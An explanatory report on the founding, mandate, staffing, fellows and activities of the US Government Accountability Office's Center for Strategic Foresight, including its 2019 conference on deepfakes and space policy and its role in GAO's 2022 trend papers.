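# The Founding and Mandate of GAO's Center for Strategic Foresight

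## Why did GAO create the Center, and what was it asked to do?

The Center for Strategic Foresight is a small unit of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits and evaluates federal programs for Congress. The Center's job is to identify and analyze emerging issues that may affect the federal government, and it relies on outside experts, whom GAO calls fellows. GAO's leaders approved the Center's charter in fiscal year 2018 and publicly launched its activities in September 2019.

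GAO is an independent, nonpartisan agency in the legislative branch with about 3,000 employees. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 created it to investigate how the government spends its money. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2018*, its staff at first mainly audited vouchers. After the Second World War they took on wider audits of economy and efficiency, and by the 1960s they were evaluating whether federal programs and policies worked. Gene Dodaro was Comptroller General, the head of GAO, when the agency set up the Center. In fiscal year 2018, GAO spent 97 percent of its engagement resources on studies Congress had requested or mandated, and 3 percent on studies it began on the Comptroller General's own authority.

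Strategic foresight is the study of several possible futures to improve decisions made now. Its usual methods are scanning (a regular search for early signs of change), trend analysis, and scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how events might unfold under different assumptions. The introduction to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Interview with Stephen Sanford, Director, GAO Center for Strategic Foresight* (2020) gives a definition from the journal *World Futures Review*: a planning tool for "considering the impact of long-term uncertainties on near-term decision making."

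Medicare, the federal health insurance program that mainly serves older Americans, shows how foresight differs from auditing and forecasting. An auditor checks whether Medicare paid last year's claims correctly. A forecaster estimates a number, such as the 81 million enrollees that the program's trustees projected for 2030, up from about 59 million in 2017. The fiscal paper in GAO's 2018 set, *Trends Affecting Government and Society*, lists things that could upset such projections. The legal provisions that hold down Medicare's costs might not last. Interest on the federal debt might cost more than expected. A war, a natural disaster or a financial crisis might force spending that none of the official long-term projections include. Participants in a scenario exercise would combine a few of these, such as a financial crisis in the same decade that the cost controls lapse, and ask what Congress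 would by then wish it had done. They would not have to think the scenario likely. GAO wrote that its trend papers "do not seek to predict the future."

### Foresight at GAO before the Center

GAO did foresight work long before it created the Center. Its staff simulated federal debt and deficits decades ahead, wrote technology assessments, and organized Comptroller General forums where outside experts discussed emerging issues. They also incorporated trends into the strategic plan, GAO's multi-year statement of its goals and priorities for serving Congress.

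GAO (2014) named seven trends as the context for its 2014–2019 plan:

- threats to national security
- fiscal sustainability and debt
- global interdependence
- science, technology, engineering and mathematics
- communication networks and information technology
- shifting roles in government
- demographic and social change

In the same document, GAO argued that oversight and insight were no longer enough. Oversight means checking agencies and their spending, and insight means finding out which programs perform well and why. GAO wrote that it "must also conduct foresight work" to identify emerging issues that pose significant risks to the nation.

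GAO released its next plan on February 22, 2018, announcing eight trends for fiscal years 2018–2023 (GAO, 2018). They covered security, the federal government's fiscal path, economics and trade, jobs and education, demographics, science and technology, governance, and the environment. GAO had combined the two technology trends from its 2014 list into one and added separate papers on jobs and education and on the environment.

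The plan's form changed more than its topics did. GAO's *Serving the Congress and the Nation* explains that the agency split the plan into three documents (goals and objectives, key efforts, and trends) so that it could update the trends and key efforts as circumstances changed. Each trend paper describes the present situation, the known facts, the key uncertainties, and then the implications, considering both 5-year and 15-year horizons. The security paper, a typical example, treats growing cyber threats as known. It treats as uncertain whether nations would agree on rules of conduct online, or whether a major cyberattack might instead provoke a violent response. It concludes that cyberattacks and terrorism do not fit the old division between overseas and homeland threats, which affects how agencies organize themselves to detect and respond to them.

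The Center formalized work GAO was already doing, and the people who had done that work went on to run the Center. According to GAO's *2019 center fellows* (2020), Stephen Sanford, the Center's director, had led the development of the 2018–2023 plan, and Sharaelle Grzesiak, the Center's foresight analyst, had led the plan's trend analysis.

Others in Washington were making the case for foresight units at about the same time. In 2016 a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises governments on management, addressed a paper to the next president, *Governing with Foresight* (Kamensky, Antonelli, Breul and colleagues, 2016). The paper distinguished foresight from ordinary strategic planning. Planners work on the nearer term, from known factors such as budgets and predictable demand for services, while foresight practitioners look further out and vary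 the assumptions. The panel's example was the interstate highway system, which President Eisenhower launched in 1956. Its planners concentrated on civil defense and did not properly anticipate that people would leave for the suburbs, that freight would shift from rail to trucks, or that the highways would divide city neighborhoods.

The panel observed that the United States had no office at the top of government to scan the horizon, although the military, foreign affairs and homeland security communities had their own. It recommended three main steps:

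- a task force to identify, within the first 100 days, five to ten future challenges that could derail the president's priorities
- a foresight function in the White House, close to decision-makers but outside the daily crises
- encouragement for foresight units and networks in the agencies

James-Christian Blockwood, the GAO executive who later oversaw the Center, attended as an observer. This links the two efforts, but no evidence shows that the panel's advice led to the Center. The panel advised the White House and executive agencies, and GAO is part of neither. Blockwood and Sanford presented the Center to the same panel three years later. The panel's members wrote in NAPA's *Panel Meeting Summary Notes* (2019) that the Center brought "new attention and impetus" to formalizing foresight in government. They recalled their 2016 recommendations but did not claim any part in founding the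 Center.

### The reasons GAO's leaders gave

GAO already published work on trends and ran forums, and it could have continued without a separate unit. Three officials have publicly explained why GAO created one, each with a different emphasis.

Sanford gave the fullest account in July 2020. He told the IBM Center for The Business of Government that GAO's strategic plans had used elements of trend analysis for years, and that its leaders then decided to emphasize foresight more formally as a capacity. He added that a small staff cannot do foresight alone, that resources are limited, and that the Center gave GAO a way to work with outside foresight experts. He called the fellows "a brain trust we can tap into."

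Dodaro spoke mostly of Congress. In *Deep Space & Deep Fakes* (2019), GAO's press release for the public launch, he tied the Center to Congress's "evolving information needs" and said that it kept GAO agile by encouraging creative and critical thinking about trends. At a meeting with the fellows earlier that year, according to INTOSAI Journal's *U.S. GAO Launches Center for Strategic Foresight* (INTOSAI is the international organization of national audit offices), he stressed the value of foresight in planning, where the fellows would complement GAO's existing advisory groups.

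Blockwood saw foresight primarily as a management tool to guide GAO as it planned its future work. Later in 2019, he said in Nextgov's *GAO Center to Educate Congress on the Big Picture of Future Tech* that it is hard to keep track of what is coming in the next 5 to 20 years, and harder to see how trends interact. GAO's specialist teams could explain a single technology in depth, while the Center would look at how that technology related to other developments.

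Sanford's point about outside experts and Blockwood's about interactions are the most concrete reasons, because each describes something GAO's existing teams were not well placed to supply. The other reasons would justify foresight work in general about as well as they justify a center. All three men ran or oversaw the Center, and in these statements none of them identified an emerging issue that GAO had missed because it lacked such a center.

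Congress does not appear to have asked for the Center. GAO's accounts of the founding cite no law or committee report, although GAO did cite such instructions for two other units from the same period. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2019 Performance Plan*, a December 2014 appropriations act directed the agency to establish its Center for Audit Excellence, which trains other audit organizations, and allowed it to charge fees. In the fiscal 2018 performance report, Dodaro wrote that a committee report had called for a new science and technology office, which became the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). The same report's entry on the Center for Strategic Foresight does not mention a congressional request. A committee report that GAO never cited could still contain a line about foresight.

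As far as is known, GAO created the Center internally. The agency's Executive Committee, made up of Dodaro, the chief operating officer, the chief administrative officer and the general counsel, approved the charter, and GAO informed Congress. If the Center has no basis in statute, the agency's leaders can change or close it as freely as they created it.

### What the charter asks for, and for whom

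Nextgov's *GAO Launches New Unit to Prepare Congress for the Future*, an article on the September 2019 launch, quotes one central sentence of the charter and paraphrases other parts. Under that sentence, the head of GAO's planning office and "other senior decision-makers at GAO" can call on the fellows for "insight and feedback" on how to plan the agency's work. Nextgov reported four subjects for this advice:

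- **Emerging trends.** This is the subject closest to what GAO was already doing in its trend papers.
- **The management of forward-looking federal programs.** The phrase is loose. It could mean the foresight efforts of other agencies, or programs such as nuclear modernization, whose costs and results lie many years ahead.
- **GAO's own strategic planning.** The strategic plan runs from four broad goals down to individual "key efforts," such as examining how federal agencies help older people to stay in their homes. Advice here can affect what GAO's auditors study.
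- **GAO's methods for analyzing new technologies and processes.** Here the fellows advise on how to carry out such studies. The technical studies themselves are work for teams such as STAA.

On this wording, the Center's direct client is GAO's senior management. The fiscal 2018 performance report supports that reading. Three of GAO's strategic goals concern the nation's problems, and a fourth concerns its own operations. GAO reported the Center under the fourth goal, in the same table as hiring, telework and computer systems, with the heading "Enhancing GAO's foresight and strategic planning capacity." The stated purpose was to improve GAO's own ability to analyze technological and societal trends and their impact on federal agencies and programs.

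Like everything GAO does, the Center's work is ultimately meant to serve Congress, but GAO's leaders often spoke in public as if the Center would serve lawmakers directly. Dodaro said at the launch that the goal was to "help prepare policymakers for future challenges." Blockwood told Nextgov that the Center would gather knowledge from the fellows and other experts and explain an issue to lawmakers in very simple terms. It might do so through a quick conversation, a formal briefing or a conference, and he did not expect its usual product to be a report.

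Blockwood said that the Center might use what GAO's audit teams learn but "isn't doing 'an audit.'" Those teams follow a quality assurance process and professional standards that GAO helped to write. Blockwood also declined to limit how far ahead or back the Center would look. Sanford said that the work was "not only for GAO, but also more broadly across government."

These descriptions are compatible, but they imply different tests of success. Suppose a fellow persuades GAO's managers to add a technology to the agency's plans, auditors study it in the usual way, and some years later a committee receives a well-timed report without ever having heard of the Center. The Center would have done its job under the charter's wording, but the result would be weak by the standard of the launch-day statements, because no policymaker learned anything from the Center itself. The narrower reading has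 the better support, since the passages that Nextgov quoted contain no duty to publish anything or to brief Congress. GAO's web page, *Center for Strategic Foresight*, later used language that allows both readings, calling the unit the agency's "principal hub" for identifying, monitoring and analyzing emerging issues facing policymakers.

### When the Center began

Published accounts give different dates for the Center's founding. INTOSAI Journal gives 2017, and Nextgov gives late 2017. GAO's web page gives 2018, as does *Event Report* (Wagner, 2019), an account of the launch conference. The press release and the first news coverage treat the Center as new in September 2019.

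Most of the disagreement comes from the federal calendar and from the gap between approving a unit and announcing it. Sanford said that the Executive Committee approved the charter in fiscal year 2018, which ran from October 1, 2017 to September 30, 2018. An approval in the last three months of 2017 would fit his statement and both of the 2017 dates. GAO's "2018" may then refer to the fiscal year, or to the year in which it chose the fellows. No account gives the exact day of the approval, so late 2017 is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The sequence runs as follows:

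- **Fiscal year 2018, probably late 2017:** the Executive Committee approves the charter.
- **2018:** GAO selects the fellows.
- **January 2019:** the Center holds what INTOSAI Journal and Nextgov both call its first meeting.
- **September 10, 2019:** GAO formally launches the Center's activities with a public conference.

Sources differ on when the Center's fellows first met. In its performance report of November 15, 2018, GAO listed among the past fiscal year's accomplishments that it had "held our first meeting with the Center for Strategic Foresight Fellows." That was at least two months before the January meeting, which Dodaro opened and INTOSAI Journal called inaugural. GAO may have held an introductory session in 2018 and later counted the January meeting as the first proper one, but neither account mentions the other meeting.

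## Where does the Center sit in GAO, and who works in it?

The Center is part of GAO's Office of Strategic Planning and External Liaison (SPEL), which prepares the agency's strategic plan and manages its relations with outside organizations in the United States and abroad. The organization chart that GAO (2026) issued in July groups SPEL, a staff office, with units such as Public Affairs rather than with the mission teams that study defense, health care and other subjects for Congress.

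When the Center launched, its director, Sanford, worked under Blockwood, SPEL's managing director. In 2020 GAO listed only three people who reported directly to the Comptroller General: the chief operating officer, the general counsel and the chief administrative officer. Blockwood presumably reported through one of them, most likely the chief operating officer, who manages the agency day to day. Sanford has since taken over SPEL, which probably shortens the Center's reporting line by one step.

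### Foresight and planning in one office

In 2020, Sanford described himself as "dual-hatted" because he led both GAO's strategic planning and the Center. He told the IBM Center for The Business of Government that this was a bit unusual and let his office "infuse foresight into our planning activities." Two years later, he told Federal News Network that he knew of few other federal agencies with the two functions "under the same roof."

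He also explained how GAO uses the Center's work on trends to guide hiring. The Center's staff and fellows identify the trends together with GAO's subject experts, who are in constant touch with Congress. GAO uses the trends to anticipate what lawmakers will ask about in the coming years, and can then hire people able to answer, such as data scientists, actuaries and engineers. For example, if the trends pointed to many questions about gene editing, GAO could recruit biologists before the first request arrived.

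Foresight is only one influence on the plan, however. Dodaro told the IBM Center that GAO's planning "starts with the Congress" and ends with GAO showing Congress a draft. The plan also does not determine most of what GAO studies, because Congress still requests or mandates nearly all of that work (96 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*). Better foresight can therefore improve GAO's readiness, which Sanford stressed, more than its choice of subjects.

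Many governments keep strategic foresight and strategic planning apart. In *Embedding Strategic Foresight into Strategic Planning and Management*, a report for the IBM Center, public administration professor George (2025) quotes a senior official at an international body: "Everybody loves strategic foresight, and everybody hates strategic planning." He warns that foresight without planning can become a "fun" game that has no effect on decisions and is easy to cut when budgets shrink. He examined four foresight units, in Singapore, Flanders, the European Commission and GAO.

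GAO's Center does well by his standards for organization. The same small group handles foresight and planning, and a planning cycle normally begins with a step devoted to the future. The Center has foresight contacts in all the key mission teams. GAO's senior executives take an intensive foresight course as part of their leadership program. Most topics come from the staff, although the goals in the strategic plan set the general direction.

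These details come from a single interview with a senior expert at the Center, and George conducted only about six hours of interviews across all four cases. He had no comparison group of agencies that keep foresight and planning separate. His publisher, the IBM Center, is also tied to GAO through its head, Daniel Chenok, who co-signed the report's foreword and was a member of a GAO advisory council in 2023. George's evidence is enough to show that GAO has joined foresight and planning, but not that its plans are better as a result. Neither he nor Sanford identifies a particular goal or hire that changed because of foresight.

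George also recommends using foresight in each annual review of a plan, since a plan written every few years can become outdated. GAO has at least given someone the job of looking ahead between plans. *Strategic Planning and Foresight Analyst*, an undated Houston Foresight repost of a SPEL vacancy notice, describes one analyst who would update the strategic plan, run the scanning program and track its results.

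### The boundary with STAA

GAO formed STAA, its science and technology team, in January 2019. STAA also deals with emerging issues, but it is a mission team. Its main long reports are technology assessments, which study a technology and its implications in depth and usually set out options for policymakers.

Blockwood used quantum computing to explain to Nextgov how the Center's work differs from STAA's. STAA would do the "deeper dive" into what the technology is and what it means, while the Center would consider it alongside other trends. Nextgov compared the Center's work to science fiction and STAA's to technical guides and textbooks, and Blockwood thought the comparison was apt, if not exact.

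In 2021, STAA issued a technology assessment of quantum computing and communications, addressed to four committees and four individual members of Congress. The Center might be better suited to examine what happens if quantum computers can break today's encryption just as agencies finish moving their identity checks online. That question involves a technology, a change in public services and the pace of government purchasing, so no single specialist team would naturally take it up.

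Blockwood added that there were no hard dividing lines between the groups, and the careers and publications of the people involved support this. Before GAO formed STAA, Sanford led the team that wrote a 2018 technology assessment on artificial intelligence, the kind of work STAA now does. A September 2022 GAO report on STAA, in turn, has a section on the team's "S&T [science and technology] Foresight Work."

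The two units have since become very unequal in size. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), a March report to Congress, put STAA's staff at 49 in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025, including 42 people with PhDs. STAA had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page "spotlights" on single topics since 2019. According to George, the Center has three GAO staff members, all with other duties.

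STAA has also moved into horizon scanning, one of the Center's basic methods. In October 2019, a month after the Center's public launch, NAPA found gaps in the scientific and technical support available to Congress, including one in horizon scanning. When GAO reported in 2025 on how it had closed that gap, it listed three things, none of them the Center: *On the Horizon*, a series of reports begun in November 2024; its Innovation Lab, which builds data science tools; and the Polaris Council, a group of outside science and technology advisers.

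Blockwood's distinction between depth and breadth is therefore only part of the difference between the units. They now differ more clearly in subject matter. STAA scans for new technologies, while the Center's trends also include the federal debt and racial disparities, which a team of scientists and engineers would have little reason to track. Their audiences differ too, since STAA works for committees and members of Congress, while the Center mostly advises the people who plan GAO's work. On purely technological trends, though, it is hard to see what the Center could add that a team almost sixty times its size could not.

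### Why the Center's work is not an audit

Dodaro told the IBM Center that anyone who audits federal funds, including state auditors and independent accountants, must follow the generally accepted government auditing standards, as GAO's own auditors do. The standards require auditors to be independent of the program they examine, gather enough suitable evidence for each finding, and obtain the views of the officials responsible.

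Work on the future cannot meet the same test of evidence. An auditor can use an agency's records to prove that it missed a deadline last year, but no records from 2035 exist yet. The Center therefore has to offer informed judgment, and the quality of that judgment depends heavily on who takes part.

The fellows discussed digital identity at their January 2019 meeting, according to INTOSAI Journal, including how faces, voices and even driving habits can now identify a person. Jens Wandel, a fellow from the United Nations, argued that citizens would accept government use of their data if they saw it serve good purposes, and would object if they saw abuse. His opinion is sensible and might lead GAO's planners to look harder at public trust in data systems, but an audit team could not publish it as a finding without first testing it.

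Blockwood described the Center's job as "convening the right level of expertise," mostly through meetings and briefings, with an occasional paper. GAO's audit reports commonly end in recommendations, which GAO tracks, and agencies and Congress typically carry out more than 70 percent of them. A briefing on how two trends might interact doesn't produce results that GAO can count in the same way.

### The founding staff

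Three GAO employees led the Center in 2019. GAO published their biographies in a roster headed "2019 center fellows."

NAPA called Blockwood the Center's executive sponsor. He had been an intelligence officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency and had held policy posts at the Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. At GAO he was responsible for the strategic plan and had helped establish both the Center for Strategic Foresight and the Center for Audit Excellence.

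Before becoming director, Sanford ran improvement programs for large companies in Brussels, Paris and London, and handled science and technology policy at the US Embassy in Moscow. As director, he had his team trained in human-centered design, a method of building services around the needs of the people who use them. He told the IBM Center that foresight helps people find opportunities in the future, that design helps them make things in the present, and that his team had combined the two in several projects around GAO.

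Sharaelle Grzesiak, the foresight analyst, had the most direct experience of foresight inside government. Before joining GAO, she had helped federal agencies set up foresight and scanning processes.

GAO does not appear to publish a budget for the Center. It requested $910.3 million in total budget authority for the whole agency for fiscal year 2027 and expected to cut almost 150 full-time positions from the previous year's level. George argues that very small foresight teams tend to survive such cuts because closing them saves so little. The Center is such a team, with three part-time staff and outside advisers.

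### The fellows

GAO named nine non-resident fellows in its press release of September 10, 2019. By their main work at the time, they fall into four groups:

- **Universities:** Andy Hines headed graduate studies in foresight at the University of Houston. Amy Webb taught foresight at New York University's Stern School of Business and had founded the Future Today Institute, which tracks emerging technologies.
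- **Foresight consultancies:** Catarina (Cat) Tully was co-founder and director of the School of International Futures. Kristel Van der Elst was co-founder and chief executive of The Global Foresight Group, and had been head of foresight at the World Economic Forum.
- **Business:** Brian Masterson, a former Air Force physician, was a medical director at the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Rosemarie Forsythe had retired from Exxon Mobil, where she worked on international political strategy. Octavio Hinojosa-Mier led the National Hispanic Corporate Council.
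- **International organizations:** Jens Wandel advised the UN secretary-general on reforms. Angela Wilkinson was a senior director at the World Energy Council and had led foresight at the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries.

Five of the nine fellows (Hines, Webb, Tully, Van der Elst and Wilkinson) had made their careers largely in foresight. GAO was thus bringing in expertise in foresight methods more than knowledge of particular federal programs, which its own auditors already had. George's interviewee likewise described the fellows as people who could answer technical questions about foresight when the staff needed help.

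The fellows were less varied than the list of their employers suggests. The School of International Futures, Tully's organization, described Van der Elst and Forsythe as colleagues in its notice of the launch, so a third of the fellows had ties to one consultancy.

Under the charter, each fellow serves a two-year term that GAO can renew. The role is advisory, and the published parts of the charter give fellows no decision-making power.

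#### Pay and conflicts of interest

The Center's fellows are apparently unpaid. That description comes from Nextgov's *Retraction* (2022), a notice withdrawing an article about GAO's use of "unpaid private-sector fellows" at the Center. Nextgov did not explain what was wrong with the article, but it reported GAO's position that the fellows had helped identify trends for the 2022 trend papers, which GAO staff researched, wrote and fact-checked. Baksh (2023), in The American Prospect, also reported that GAO's advisers and consultants are unpaid.

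No conflict-of-interest rules specific to the fellows are public. Because GAO is part of the legislative branch, it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The second law opens the workings of many executive-branch advisory groups to the public. GAO says it follows the "spirit" of the first. Baksh mainly criticized the Polaris Council, some of whose members work for organizations with corporate funding. She argued that when GAO does not pay its advisers, the interests of those who do may conflict with the public's.

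GAO's spokesman, Chuck Young, replied that the council's advice was "strictly advisory" and had no bearing on GAO's direction or on the policy options it offered. That defense would be weaker for the Center, because under the charter the fellows advise GAO on how to plan its work, which is a question of direction. UnitedHealth, for instance, sells Medicare plans, and GAO audits Medicare. The risk is fairly narrow, since a fellow could at most influence which subjects GAO's managers notice, and auditors would still reach their own findings. There is no public evidence that any fellow has used the position to help an employer, but without published rules or minutes, outsiders have no good way to check.

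#### Changes in the roster

GAO's later roster lists eight names and omits Forsythe's. GAO has not publicly explained why. The roster is still headed "2019 center fellows," so she may have left within months of the launch, or GAO may have removed her name later without changing the heading.

In early 2026, GAO's web page on the Center still described it as "currently" having eight fellows and linked to a PDF roster of the fellows and team. The roster is out of date. It lists Blockwood as SPEL's managing director, but the chart that GAO (2021) issued that February already showed the post as vacant.

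George also reported eight fellows in September 2025, which gives the number some separate support, but he did not name them. GAO chose the original group in 2018, so anyone from it still serving in early 2026 would have needed three renewals. Some clearly stayed beyond their first term, since three fellows spoke at a GAO event in 2021. There is no known announcement of a later group, so either the same eight people have advised GAO since the beginning, or GAO has replaced some of them without announcing it.

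## What has the Center done since its launch, and how has its role changed?

The Center's main activities in 2019 were a meeting of its fellows in January and a public conference in September. Its best-documented work since then has been helping GAO choose the trends for its 2022–2027 strategic plan. Apart from the conference, GAO's web page on the Center lists only one event, an online panel in 2021.

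### The 2019 meeting and conference

The January meeting dealt mainly with identity, meaning how people prove who they are and who holds the data that proves it. According to INTOSAI Journal, Dodaro linked the subject to GAO's existing work, noting that cybersecurity had been on the agency's High Risk List since 1997 and that GAO had identified protecting privacy and sensitive data as one of four major cybersecurity challenges. The High Risk List is GAO's public list of the federal programs and operations it considers most vulnerable or most in need of reform.

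The fellows saw a clear benefit in digital identity, because a credible system helps people get essential government services. They also saw risks to privacy and civil liberties, especially where a few large players have unprecedented access to data and government policy lags behind. These concerns went beyond the usual audit question of whether an agency protects the data it holds. INTOSAI Journal did not report any decision or publication from the meeting.

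The conference, titled "From Deep Fakes to Deep Space," took place in Washington on September 10, 2019. Sanford moderated, and Wagner recorded what the speakers said. In *GAO's new futurism center intends to tackle space, 'deepfakes'*, Nyczepir described deepfakes and space as early priorities for the Center.

Three outside experts discussed space policy. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on space security, said that more than 80 countries had assets in space and about two dozen could launch their own. Ben Roberts of Moon Express, a lunar lander company, expected the US government to rely largely on private firms for the science and services of space development. He said about 100 companies worldwide were preparing to launch constellations of small satellites. Samson warned that thousands of new objects would be hard to track, and that debris would become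 more dangerous as more people went into space. Some countries were also developing ways to attack satellites, and India had tested such a weapon that March. She thought agreements against weapons in space would be only as effective as their implementation, and that countries' bad relations on Earth would extend into orbit.

The deepfakes panel had two speakers, Peter Singer of the think tank New America and Clinton Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute. A deepfake is usually a recording that someone has faked or altered with AI. Watts used the word more broadly, for false information spread through inauthentic identities, and much of the panel was about disinformation on social media. Singer gave the example of Lady Gaga fans who made an organized attack on the film *Venom* look like a spontaneous movement. *Venom* opened on the same day as Gaga's film *A Star Is Born*.

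Watts wanted governments to agree not to use deepfakes. He also proposed a system for verifying information and "nutrition labeling" to help people judge it. Singer argued for a right to know whether something is fake. He compared the problem to public health, where officials manage risks they can never fully remove, and thought Estonia's schools and political leaders had shown that the problem could be managed.

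None of the five panelists was a fellow of the Center. Two fellows, Masterson and Hinojosa-Mier, held a separate roundtable, and Michael Crow, the president of Arizona State University, gave a keynote on innovation and global competition. So the Center was acting as a convener, much as Blockwood had described it. The panels were less of an exercise in foresight, because the speakers mostly described problems that people could already see. Wagner's account mentions no scenarios, and Nextgov also described both subjects as closer to the present than to the future.

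### Did the conference become annual?

Later that month, Blockwood told Nextgov that he expected the conference to become an annual event and that the Center was considering others. The Center also planned to look into genome editing, brain augmentation, 5G, quantum computing, artificial intelligence and several other subjects.

GAO appears not to have held a second conference. The Center's web page lists only the 2019 conference and the 2021 panel. The COVID-19 pandemic probably ruled out a similar event in person in 2020, but GAO could have met online, as it did the next year, and it does not appear to have explained why it didn't repeat the conference. By July 2020, Sanford was describing different work. In the published summary of his interview with the IBM Center for The Business of Government, he discussed partnerships, the fellows' advice and design projects inside GAO, but no further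 conference.

The 2021 panel was part of an online event that GAO (2021) held to close its centennial year. GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, led the first half, on science and technology. Sanford led the second half, on global trends, with three fellows (Van der Elst, Wandel and Wilkinson) and Jason Bair, a director in GAO's international affairs and trade team.

Van der Elst spoke most directly about what a foresight unit should do. She said people usually plan by projecting the past forward, which gives them a sense of control but fails when change is fast. They then tend either to live one day at a time or to worry about everything that might go wrong, and foresight gives that worry some structure. A company that bets badly on the future can go under, but a public institution usually can't, so it has to prepare for several outcomes.

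She also made two criticisms of how governments practice foresight. She said that it remains a thought experiment unless it is "hardwired" into present decisions, and that public institutions ask what might happen much more often than they ask which future people want and whose wishes count. GAO can act on the first point through its own planning. The second is harder for a nonpartisan agency, since choosing among desirable futures is mostly a job for elected politicians.

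Wandel argued that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, leaves out the damage that economic activity does to people and the environment, as well as some of the benefits of investing in people. He wanted additional measures that would count future costs in the present. His test case was orbital debris. More objects in orbit make collisions more likely, and each collision creates fragments that can cause further collisions, until parts of space become unusable for generations. He said governments could still prevent this, and that whether they did would show if they had learned anything from climate change.

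The event also gives some idea of the Center's standing inside GAO. Dodaro described three ways GAO was strengthening its ability to look ahead: strategic planning, the Center, and science and technology work. He spent one sentence on the Center and several minutes on science and technology, for which he planned to ask Congress for more money.

Representative Robin Kelly of Illinois, in a statement that Grzesiak read at the event, said the Center, STAA and GAO's Innovation Lab play a "critical role" in helping Congress with complex challenges. Will Hurd, a former representative from Texas, praised the same three in a recorded message. Their praise may partly reflect the anniversary, since neither gave an example of something the Center had done for Congress.

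### The twelve trends of 2022

GAO published its 2022–2027 strategic plan on March 15, 2022, with twelve trend papers in a separate volume. The papers cover developments that GAO thought likely to affect government and society over the next 5 to 15 years, about the same horizon as in the 2018 set. GAO's *From Preparing for Biological Incidents, to Global and Domestic Threats* (2022) gives the full list, which falls roughly into three groups:

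- **Long-standing concerns:** national security threats; fiscal sustainability and debt; science, technology and the innovation economy.
- **Subjects that the pandemic had made more urgent:** catastrophic biological incidents; changes to how and where people work; global supply chains; online learning; health technologies.
- **Other subjects:** racial and ethnic disparities; security in an increasingly digital world; sustainable development; the space environment.

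Sanford told Federal News Network that his office talked to GAO's own subject experts, collected outside views, did its own research, and combined the results. GAO names the Center's fellows among the experts it consulted "to identify these trends," which credits them with helping to choose the subjects but not with writing the papers. GAO has not said which trends the fellows suggested or whether they persuaded it to leave any out.

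GAO's strategic plan remains the clearest public example of the Center carrying out its charter. Dodaro linked the two in the press release, saying that GAO had established the Center and publishes a strategic plan to help prioritize its audit work and prepare the government for future uncertainties.

Congress chooses most of GAO's individual studies, so GAO (2023) described planning as a way to keep its work as a whole aligned with a set of goals. In a video about the twelve trends, GAO said the trends would inform its more forward-looking work, such as its models of federal debt and its technology assessments.

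Sanford stressed that the trends cut across programs and agencies, and gave health technology as one example. New vaccines and gene editing can bring great benefits, but they cost money, and health spending was already growing faster than the economy. A committee that looked only at the medical benefits would miss the effect on the federal debt, which has a separate trend paper. AI in health care would raise further questions about privacy and fairness. Blockwood had said the Center should look for this sort of interaction.

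#### Do the papers only extend the recent past?

In a Federal News Network interview, Tom Temin asked Sanford how GAO could be sure it was "not simply projecting the last five years, five years ahead."

The list gives him some support. The COVID-19 pandemic had just pushed five of the twelve subjects into the news. In 2018, GAO had not devoted a paper to pandemics.

Sanford replied that GAO was using the trends to prepare for Congress's questions, not to make predictions, which he called "a fool's errand." He said almost any futurist over the past few decades would have listed pandemic flu among their top five concerns. In his view, the risk was known, and the question was whether the government as a whole had planned for it.

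If GAO wants to be ready for lawmakers' questions, it makes sense to start with recent events, because lawmakers ask about them. In 2022, it would have been odd for GAO to have nobody ready to answer questions about supply chains.

The pandemic is a less helpful example for him, though. If experts had worried about one for decades, a foresight exercise in 2018 was a natural place to highlight it. If the trends mostly follow what Congress already cares about, GAO's subject experts, who talk to Congress all the time, could supply much of the list without outside fellows. The fellows are most useful for subjects that lawmakers have not yet noticed, and it is hard to find such a subject among the twelve.

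### From the conference to GAO's later work on deepfakes

GAO may have taken up deepfakes in its other work because the Center raised the subject. The timing is consistent with this, since GAO published a two-page explainer on deepfakes in STAA's series on February 20, 2020, five months after the conference.

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2020) defines a deepfake as an AI-manipulated video, photo or audio recording that seems real. Most deepfakes are pornographic and disproportionately victimize women, though people can also use them to influence elections or incite unrest. Anyone with basic computing skills and a home computer can make one. Some detection tools look for unrealistic details, such as unnatural blinking, but deepfake techniques change quickly.

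The explainer ends with questions for policymakers, some of which resemble the conference speakers' proposals. GAO asked whether manipulated media should carry labels and whether people should be able to trace media to its origin. Watts had called for similar labeling and verification. GAO returned to the subject in an October 2020 blog post, *Deconstructing Deepfakes*, after Microsoft and Intel had each introduced a detection tool.

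GAO does not appear to have credited the Center for any of this. The explainer lists only the 2018 technology assessment on AI under "selected GAO work." Sanford led that assessment, but it came out before the Center's public launch and was not a Center product.

There are other reasons to doubt a strong link. Deepfakes were already a popular subject in 2019, when the company Deeptrace published a survey of them that GAO's explainer cites. Labeling was obvious enough that many people could have thought of it independently. The conference panel was largely about disinformation campaigns, while the explainer is about AI-manipulated recordings. The conference may have drawn some attention to the subject inside GAO, but the known evidence shows only that the explainer came after the conference.

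The case for the Center's influence is slightly stronger on space policy, the conference's other subject. Samson discussed debris in 2019, Wandel discussed it again in 2021, and GAO made the space environment one of its twelve trends in 2022. GAO says the fellows helped identify those trends. But the subject could have come from GAO's auditors, who regularly review federal space programs. Wandel's talk probably came too late to affect the new plan, which Dodaro said at the same event was nearly ready.

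### New leaders and a new plan

By the centennial event in 2021, Sanford had become SPEL's managing director while remaining the Center's director. According to a later biography from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, he also oversees strategic planning, GAO's relations with other audit bodies at home and abroad, and the Center for Audit Excellence. He had more authority as a result, but presumably less time for the Center for Strategic Foresight. Grzesiak, its foresight analyst in 2019, was its assistant director by 2021.

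The change at the top of GAO matters more, because Dodaro had supported the Center from the beginning. He had left by March 2026, when Orice Williams Brown testified to a House subcommittee as Acting Comptroller General (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). She still held that position in the autumn. GAO introduced a September video interview with her about the agency's future by saying that policymakers now wanted greater efficiency and faster results. A unit that looks 5 to 15 years ahead can contribute to those goals, but it is not the most obvious way to meet them.

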